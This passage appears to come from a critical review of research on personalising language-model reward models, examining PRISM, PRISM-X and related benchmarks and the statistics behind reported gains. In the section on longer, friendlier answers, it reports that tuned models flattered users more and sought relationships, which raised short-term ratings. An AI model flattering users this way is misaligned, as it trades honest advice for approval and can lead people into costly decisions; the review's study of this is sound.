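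Every method, including the user-blind model, does about as well on unseen people as on seen ones, so the similar scores do not show that personalisation itself transfers. Training on other participants' choices raised accuracy on unseen people by almost 5 points. Personalisation added another 0.7 points when both models used the same embeddings (the numerical summaries of the text that they take as input). The gain was 1.0 points with newer embeddings, which the user-blind model did not use. The personalised models probably learned little about the individuals in their training data, since they should otherwise have predicted those people better than strangers.

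SynthesizeMe's judge scored 63.4% here and 55.2% on PersonalRewardBench with the same 8B model. The preference pairs in the two tests differ in several ways, but a gap this large supports the suspicion that PersonalRewardBench's last filter penalises judges.

The ablations removed one part of the method at a time. Without the rehearsal of adaptation, accuracy on unseen people fell to 63.1%, about a point below the user-blind model, so fitting separate weights to each person from a few choices made predictions worse than not personalising at all. More than half of the gain from rehearsal came from recovering that loss, and the remaining 0.7 points are the method's lead over the user-blind model. No ablation tested the starting weights without adaptation, so it is unclear how much of that lead depends on the new person's choices. Some of it probably does, because accuracy rose steadily as unseen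 people supplied more examples.

On Reddit summaries, the personalised model scored 1.2 points higher than the user-blind model when it had 50 pairs from each unseen person. The test included only 20 unseen people.

*One Adapts to Any* also reports 38% accuracy on PRISM for the worst-predicted 10% of users. Chance alone could produce a figure below 50%, so it may not mean that these users' tastes are opposite to the majority's. If every user had ten test pairs and the model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

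### Borrowing preferences from similar people

P-GenRM, from Zhang and colleagues, takes three of a person's past choices and the new message as input. It generates a persona suited to the situation, turns it into weighted criteria, and scores each reply against them. The model was first trained to imitate reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions and coverage of the person's stated preferences.

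The 8B version of P-GenRM scored 65.3% on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, 2 points above a user-blind reward model. On Chatbot Arena it scored 72.7%, a lead of 5.5 points. The standard error for each model is about 0.6 points on PRISM and 2 on Chatbot Arena, so the PRISM gap is probably real and the Chatbot Arena gap is borderline. Neither gap can be credited to personalisation with confidence, because P-GenRM generates written reasoning before it scores, while the user-blind model outputs a number directly. The comparison lacks a control model that generates the same kind of reasoning without any information about the person.

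On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM also needed at least three past choices per person to beat the user-blind model, which was 67.2% accurate. Versions trained with one and two choices were 59.8% and 64.6% accurate. Accuracy rose to 72.7% with three choices and did not improve with a fourth.

Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy further by averaging several ratings of the same reply. Some ratings came from repeated readings of the person's own history, and others came from the histories of similar people, an idea taken from recommendation systems. P-GenRM sorts people into 50 groups by their inferred preferences and uses the histories of the most similar members of the person's group.

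| Ratings averaged | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the person's history | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the person's history | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 from the person's history, 8 from similar people's | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 from the person's history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the person's history, 8 from similar people's | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from the person's history, 16 from similar people's | 72.6% | 64.6% |
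| 8 from similar people's histories only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from repeating the ratings, which evens out the model's inconsistency. With 16 ratings in total, replacing half of them with similar people's adds 1.0 point on Chatbot Arena and 0.8 on PRISM, both within the standard errors. Borrowing from 16 people removes the benefit, perhaps because the less similar ones add noise. Similar people's histories alone predicted PRISM choices worse than a model trained on everyone and given no information about the user.

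Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on new people and a new task using LaMP-QA, a collection of online questions that Ma and colleagues also used. Six language models answered the questions, and three models scored the answers against each person's criteria. Adding up the scores within each subject area gave a reference ranking of the six models. P-GenRM received three items from each person's history, scored the same answers and produced its own ranking. The average correlation between its ranking and the reference was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a far larger model without personalised training.

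This evidence is very weak. With six items, the smallest possible change in a rank correlation is 0.057. P-GenRM was one such step behind Qwen3-235B in one subject area and one step ahead in the other two. None of its three correlations would be statistically significant on its own. The test also adds up scores over many people before ranking the items, so individual differences largely cancel out. A reward model could therefore do well by giving higher scores to language models that write good answers in general, without adapting to anyone.

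### Small samples and noisy choices

Some later results on PRISM look much better. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) starts from a list of 42 attributes, such as "concise" and "empathetic". For each past choice, the method finds three attributes that, when added to the prompt, make the preferred reply more likely. For a new message, it reuses the attributes from the most similar earlier message. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 66.6% on PRISM, compared with 57.2% when the same model simply received the person's history.

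Each run used ten people with about 20 pairs each and tested on a fifth of the pairs, or about 40. Chance should make accuracy vary by 7 or 8 points between samples of this size, so a 9-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks. The reported standard deviations across three such samples, between 0.2 and 1.0 points, are surprisingly small. Yu and colleagues also shuffled the pairs before splitting them, so the same message could appear in both training and test data, sometimes with the same winning reply. The examples they label as PRISM are summaries of Reddit posts, which suggests a mix-up with their other dataset.

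Other studies test on even fewer new people. *PersRM-R1* has no authors in common between training and testing, but its standard test set has five authors and its test of new genres has three. A test with so few people cannot establish how accuracy varies from person to person, however many pairs it contains.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, used a model judge to score how personal written answers were, instead of measuring pairwise accuracy. On PRISM, the number of examples affected this score far more than the method of using them. The paper's method scored 4.28 with one example and 5.79 with eight. Placing the examples in an unmodified model's prompt gave 4.11 with one, slightly below the 4.18 with none, and 5.84 with eight.

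People's inconsistency makes small gains even harder to detect. If 20% of choices are mistakes, the measured gain is only 60% of the true gain, so Meta Reward Modeling's 0.7 points would correspond to a true gain of about 1.2. Random mistakes tend to hide a benefit rather than create one, but they also increase the amount of data a test needs. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, distinguishing a 0.7-point gain from chance takes about 8,000 independent pairs. SynthesizeMe's PRISM test had about 3,000, judging by its intervals.

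### New people with familiar tastes

Even a large and reliable gain on new people would not show transfer to new preference dimensions, because a random split draws those people from the same pool as the training users and so almost never holds out a whole dimension. Suppose one PRISM participant in 50 dislikes numbered lists. A training set of 643 people would contain about 13 who do, and the chance that it would contain none is about two in a million.

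When users are simulated, new users are certain to share preferences with those seen in training. One of Shenfeld and colleagues' datasets has seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits. Each user has two of the 14 traits, which gives 84 users, so a new user usually combines traits that others already have. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes further training on a new person's choices at test time, but evaluates this on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. In UF-P-4, every new person belongs to one of the same four types.

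PReF's formula shows why new combinations of preferences are much easier to handle than new dimensions. With base functions for detail and warmth, the model can represent someone who wants detail without warmth, even if nobody in training had that combination, because it only needs different weights. But suppose a new person cares about humour, and two answers are equal in detail and warmth. Both answers get the same reward whatever the weights, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, however many more of the person's choices it sees. If humorous answers also tend to be warm, the model will do better on other pairs, but only because the dimensions overlap.

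The base functions depend on who was in the training data. If every training user valued detail and warmth in the same proportion, the model could learn only that combination from their choices, not detail and warmth separately. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically and identifies user diversity as the condition for recovering the parts that affect decisions.

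In Meta Reward Modeling, two base functions worked as well on PRISM as any larger number. With only two functions, people's rankings can differ only in how they weigh one score against the other. PReF benefited from up to six functions on a relabelled version of PRISM, where GPT-4o made the choices based on written profiles. PRISM's participants surely differ in more than one way, so a few noisy choices per person are probably not enough to reveal the other differences.

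Written personas are not limited to a fixed list of dimensions, so they could in principle describe a taste that no training user had. Zhang and colleagues point out that P-GenRM's criteria include qualities that PRISM participants were not asked to rate, such as philosophical engagement and nuance. But a model can produce such criteria without predicting anyone's choices better. PRISM does not record which dimension decided each choice, so P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM cannot show whether it succeeds on unfamiliar preferences or only on familiar ones.

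## Do the gains hold when real people judge them?

High accuracy on PRISM shows that a model can pick between replies written in 2023, but it doesn't show that the model writes answers people like better. Kirk and colleagues tested this in *PRISM-X*. They trained models on PRISM's ratings, and in September 2025 they brought back 530 of the original 1,500 participants to compare those models without knowing which was which.

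### Four models, compared blind

Each participant talked to four models:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO training on all the PRISM participants' choices together.
- **Individual:** the same model after similar training, but with a learned code for each person.
- **Prompted:** an untuned Llama 3.1 with a profile of the participant in its instructions.

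The individual model uses P-DPO, the method that Li, Zhou and colleagues tried on P-Soups. Each person has a code about as long as ten words of input. The code is a weighted mix of ten components shared across people, so what the model learns from one person can help with others. Half of the training loss uses the person's own code, and half uses a generic code that captures what people like in general.

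The prompted model had 8 or 70 billion parameters. The participant profile it received contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus the participant's written instructions from 2023 and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices. Each participant saw one of these four versions, chosen at random.

Participants typed an opening message, saw one reply from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. They did this for each of the three conversation types from PRISM and for a new one, emotional wellbeing.

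### Individual tuning added little to pooled tuning

The last three columns of the table give differences from the generic model. The final column uses participants' ratings, also from 0 to 100, of how likely it was that the model knew their preferences.

| Model | First reply chosen | Rating | Weekly price | Seemed personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | +6.99 |
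| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | +5.54 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | −3.88 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped, but about three-quarters of the rating gain came from pooled training, which uses no information about the individual. The individual model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. Few people would notice that difference, because one person's ratings typically varied by about 22 points between conversations.

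This small lead was statistically significant for ratings, borderline for first replies and subscription prices, and absent from the final rankings, where the individual model beat the pooled one in an estimated 51% of comparisons.

The rating gap also depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had more of them than the others. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for errors statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead removed the affected conversations, the gap fell to 0.9 points. It fell to 0.7 when they removed every trial with an error, and to 0.4 when they removed every affected participant. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so none of these gaps is clearly different from zero. The first-reply percentages already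 exclude trials with errors, so they are better evidence that individual tuning helped a little.

P-DPO won 89% of comparisons with an untuned model on P-Soups, where GPT-4 was the judge. With real people, it won about 59% of comparisons with the generic Llama. The two tests used different starting models and different kinds of users. A P-Soups user has one fixed preference and thousands of comparisons that express it, while a PRISM participant has many preferences and an average of at most about 45 comparisons.

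Participants' sense of personalisation did not reliably indicate whether a model had any information about them. They thought the pooled model was more likely to know their preferences than the generic one, although neither had any personal data, and they ranked the prompted model last. In 79% of trials, the reply that seemed most personal was also the one they liked best, so their judgements of personalisation may have reflected little more than how good they found the reply.

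### Longer, friendlier and more flattering answers

All the models had instructions to answer in about 50 words, but first replies averaged 355 characters for the two tuned models, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters went with 57% higher odds of a reply being chosen. The next table compares both tuned models with the generic one before and after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no advantage.

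| Measure | Individual | Pooled | Individual, length controlled | Pooled, length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, first reply chosen | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Odds ratio, ranked best | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Rating | +5.78 | +4.33 | +3.26 | +2.54 |

Kirk and colleagues infer from the advantage the individual model keeps after controlling for length that tuning to the person has benefits beyond longer text. But that advantage is over the generic model, so it includes any gains that pooled training would also have produced. Against the pooled model, the individual model's lead in ratings falls to about 0.7 points, and its lead in rankings disappears. Only its lead in first replies stays about the same, which suggests that length does not explain it. Controlling for length may also remove too much from the ratings and rankings, since people talk longer with a model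 they like, which produces more text.

The tuned models also differed in conversational style. GPT-5.4 graded every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher on specificity. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even when the conversations were the same length. If these traits caused the higher ratings, the extra specificity would have added about 2.2 points, the extra sycophancy 1.1 and the extra relationship-seeking 0.7.

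Part of the gain is therefore in qualities that please people during a short conversation but may serve them badly later. A user who wants an honest opinion of a business plan might rate a flattering reply highly and then lose money on the plan. Neither a two-minute conversation nor a preference pair can reveal that loss.

### A topic absent from training

Emotional wellbeing was not one of PRISM's conversation types, so Kirk and colleagues used it to test whether the gains carried over to a new type. The individual model's rating was 6.0 points above the generic model's on the three familiar types and 5.3 points above on wellbeing. The pooled model's lead was 4.5 points on the familiar types and 3.7 on wellbeing. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the margins of error are about 3 points, so the real drop could be more than half of either model's lead.

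This is transfer across topics. Someone who liked warm, detailed replies about family in 2023 may well like them about stress in 2025, and warmth and detail were already in the training data. Transfer across preference dimensions would require the model to satisfy a preference that no training pair had revealed, and PRISM has no labels to identify such a preference. The pooled model's gains carried over about as well as the individual model's, so much of what transferred was probably qualities that most people like.

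Wellbeing may not have been an entirely new topic either, because PRISM's values-guided conversations invited people to discuss family and relationships. The individual model already had a learned code for every participant, so PRISM-X contains no test on unseen users.

### Profiles in the prompt

The prompted model's poor result matters because commercial chatbots mostly personalise by adding saved facts or summaries to the model's instructions. Its short replies explain much of the result. With reply length controlled, it did about as well as the generic model in first choices and rankings, though its ratings were still 2 points lower. Lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause, because the 70-billion-parameter versions scored 6 points below the 8-billion ones. Kirk and colleagues caution that they did not optimise the prompts and that stronger models probably use profiles better.

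A larger experiment at Google DeepMind also found little benefit. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and a third group's had no personal information. People in the first two groups noticed the personalisation but did not rate the chatbot as more useful, competent or appropriate than the third group did.

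After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The chatbot that used summaries had none yet, so knowledge about the user cannot explain the difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have changed how it behaved. Each person used only one chatbot, which makes small differences harder to detect than in PRISM-X's side-by-side comparisons.

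*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with participants preferring a personalised assistant's response in 62% of comparisons. They judged 40 pairs of illustrated everyday situations, in which the responses differed mostly in timing, tone and how much the assistant did without asking. Participants also tended to prefer assistants that asked before acting, so an assistant designed around that shared preference might have won many of the same comparisons without any information about the individual.

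### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographics, written values and 2023 instructions. In the easier version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the harder version, it received only the topic and held its own conversations before ranking the models.

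The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, so tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other, and random rankings average 0. As a benchmark for consistency, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

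| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Averaged over everyone, the overall strengths implied by GPT-4o's rankings of the four models correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or above. But a high correlation is easier to reach with only four models and fairly large differences between the tuned and untuned ones. In the easier version, GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model above the individual one, while people slightly preferred the individual one. This comparison isolates the benefit of adapting to a person, although the human gap was so small that GPT-4o's error is not surprising.

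The individual results look even weaker against a baseline that ignores differences between participants and always ranks the models in the overall human order: individual, pooled, generic, prompted. Kirk and colleagues' estimates of how often each model beats each of the others imply that this ranking would order about 59% of model pairs as a typical participant did, for a tau of 0.18. GPT-4o did only slightly better when given the real conversations, and worse when it held its own conversations. It did not know which model was which, so it could not have used this ranking. But shared taste could account for all of its agreement with participants, and none of the simulations left out the profile to measure its effect.

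GPT-4o's rankings depended partly on the order of the models, which helps explain why it did well on average and poorly for individuals. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last 7%. People ranked each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because the order was random, this bias evened out over thousands of rankings, but it could easily change any single one.

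The simulated users also held different conversations. They favoured standard policy debates such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The messages GPT-4o wrote for the simulated users were more polished, repeated details from the profile and flattered the models far more. Real users and models tended to flatter each other more as a conversation went on, whereas more flattery from a simulated user led the model to flatter less in its next reply. A method tested only on simulated users could therefore behave differently with real ones, even if the judge's final verdicts were perfect.

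### Labels and verdicts from models

These results matter for benchmarks that use a language model in place of a person. Shenfeld and colleagues relabelled PRISM by having GPT-4o predict participants' choices from their profiles, which is similar to the easier simulation in PRISM-X. Labels made this way probably don't match the participants' own choices well. The problem is smaller for P-Soups, whose users are defined only by a written preference. GPT-4 can apply "concise and to the point" without knowing anything else about the user, although it and human raters still disagreed about which method was best.

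Researchers often check a model judge against other people who read the same profile. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students made 419 judgements in total, and a model judge's verdicts matched their majority verdict in 90% of cases. This shows that the model interprets a profile much as other outsiders do, but the profile's owner might disagree with all of them.

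Models have done worse when their predictions are checked against people's own judgments. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four model judges could predict which parts of a personalised research report its user would dislike. The judges saw examples and the user's papers, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared models' predictions with individual learners' actual ratings, and for many models the correlation was only about 0.1. Giving the models example ratings improved all of them, and the best reached a correlation of 0.479.

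Past judgements therefore seem a better basis for a simulated user than a description. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses an evaluator's earlier decisions and the reasoning behind them. But this approach is circular, because a simulator that could reliably predict a new person's choices from a few old ones would already have solved the task the benchmark is supposed to test.

Giving the judge a profile affects its verdicts. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator preferred the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons without the user's profile and 54.8% with it, a majority in both cases.

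Simulated users can also distort tests of practical tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares how well AI agents perform with simulated users and with people in the United States. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Averages over all tasks could hide both errors.

GPT-4o was already an old model by the time of the PRISM-X experiment, and better simulators now exist. The results are a reason to check a simulator against the people it represents, but they don't show a limit on how good simulators could become.

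### Do people disagree about which model is best?

Individual tuning can offer much only if people prefer different answers, and one study appears to show that they do. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users, then compared each user's ranking with the ranking based on everyone's votes.

They calculated the rankings in two ways. In the Elo system, every model starts with the same rating and gains or loses points after each vote. The Bradley–Terry method estimates each model's strength from all of a person's votes at once. The average correlation between personal and overall rankings was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. Taken literally, the second figure means that the public leaderboard is almost no help in predicting how a typical user would rank the models.

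Sparse data could explain much of this. The study includes anyone with at least 25 votes, and the average user had 59 prompts. Each vote compares two models, so someone with 25 votes has seen each of the 20 models two or three times on average. A model that wins one of its two comparisons could have almost any true win rate with that user.

As a rough calculation, if everyone had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chance alone would lower the correlation between a person's observed win rates and the true ones to about 0.43 with 25 votes. With 59 votes, the correlation would be about 0.59. Shared tastes and small samples could therefore produce something close to the Elo result.

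Elo and Bradley–Terry used the same votes, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 reflects the methods more than the users. Gârbacea and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry detects personal preferences that Elo smooths towards the consensus. But each person's Elo ratings come only from that person's votes, so any smoothing is towards the common starting rating. Bradley–Terry is also unstable with so few votes. A model that wins all of its comparisons has no finite best-fitting strength, so its position depends on how the software handles that case.

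The confidence interval for the Bradley–Terry average runs from −0.01 to 0.10, which shows that the average would be similar for another sample of such users, but not that any one person's ranking is reliable. Comparing two halves of the same person's votes would be more informative, because if the halves produce different rankings, that person's ranking cannot be expected to match anyone else's.

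Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict personal rankings from the topics and writing style of people's prompts. For Elo, this reduced the error by 35% compared with assuming that everyone had the average ranking. This is weak evidence of real differences between users, because they tested on only 18 people and chose the prediction model's design by its performance on those same people. Topics also complicate the interpretation, since a programmer and a novelist may rank models differently because the models have different strengths, even if the two people would agree on every individual answer.

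PRISM-X avoids some of these problems because every participant compared all four models on the same message. Participants may still have disagreed about which model was best, since the most popular model's first reply was the favourite less than a third of the time. Some of the other choices must reflect chance, though.

### How stable are people's preferences?

People's general wishes for AI seem to last. Kirk and colleagues report that 92% of returning participants still endorsed their 2023 instructions. When invited to edit the text, 47% did, but most changes were small. This stability is striking because the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. Only one of the 20 themes in the instructions, a wish for guidance tailored to the user, became significantly more common, rising from 42% of instructions in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

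However, broad instructions leave most choices open, since several replies to the same message can all be honest, polite and clear. Half of the prompted models received these instructions, and people still liked them less than the generic model.

Even detailed criteria may not capture how someone judges. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers adjusted Llama 3.1 8B to imitate each expert, first with a description of the expert's background and then with the expert's own scoring criteria as well. Adding the criteria lowered the model's accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one and left it unchanged for one. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. Another possible explanation is that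 the method of adjusting the model handles long descriptions badly.

When Lin and colleagues had experts score some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same and the rest had moved by one point. The sample may have been as small as eight scores, and a one-point change may not affect which of two proposals an expert prefers. But choices between answers can change much faster. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days, and their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the strong ones.

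PRISM-X's individual model predicted people's tastes from choices they had made almost two years earlier. If everyday tastes change faster than general principles, some of what the model had learned was out of date, and more recent choices might have produced a larger gain.
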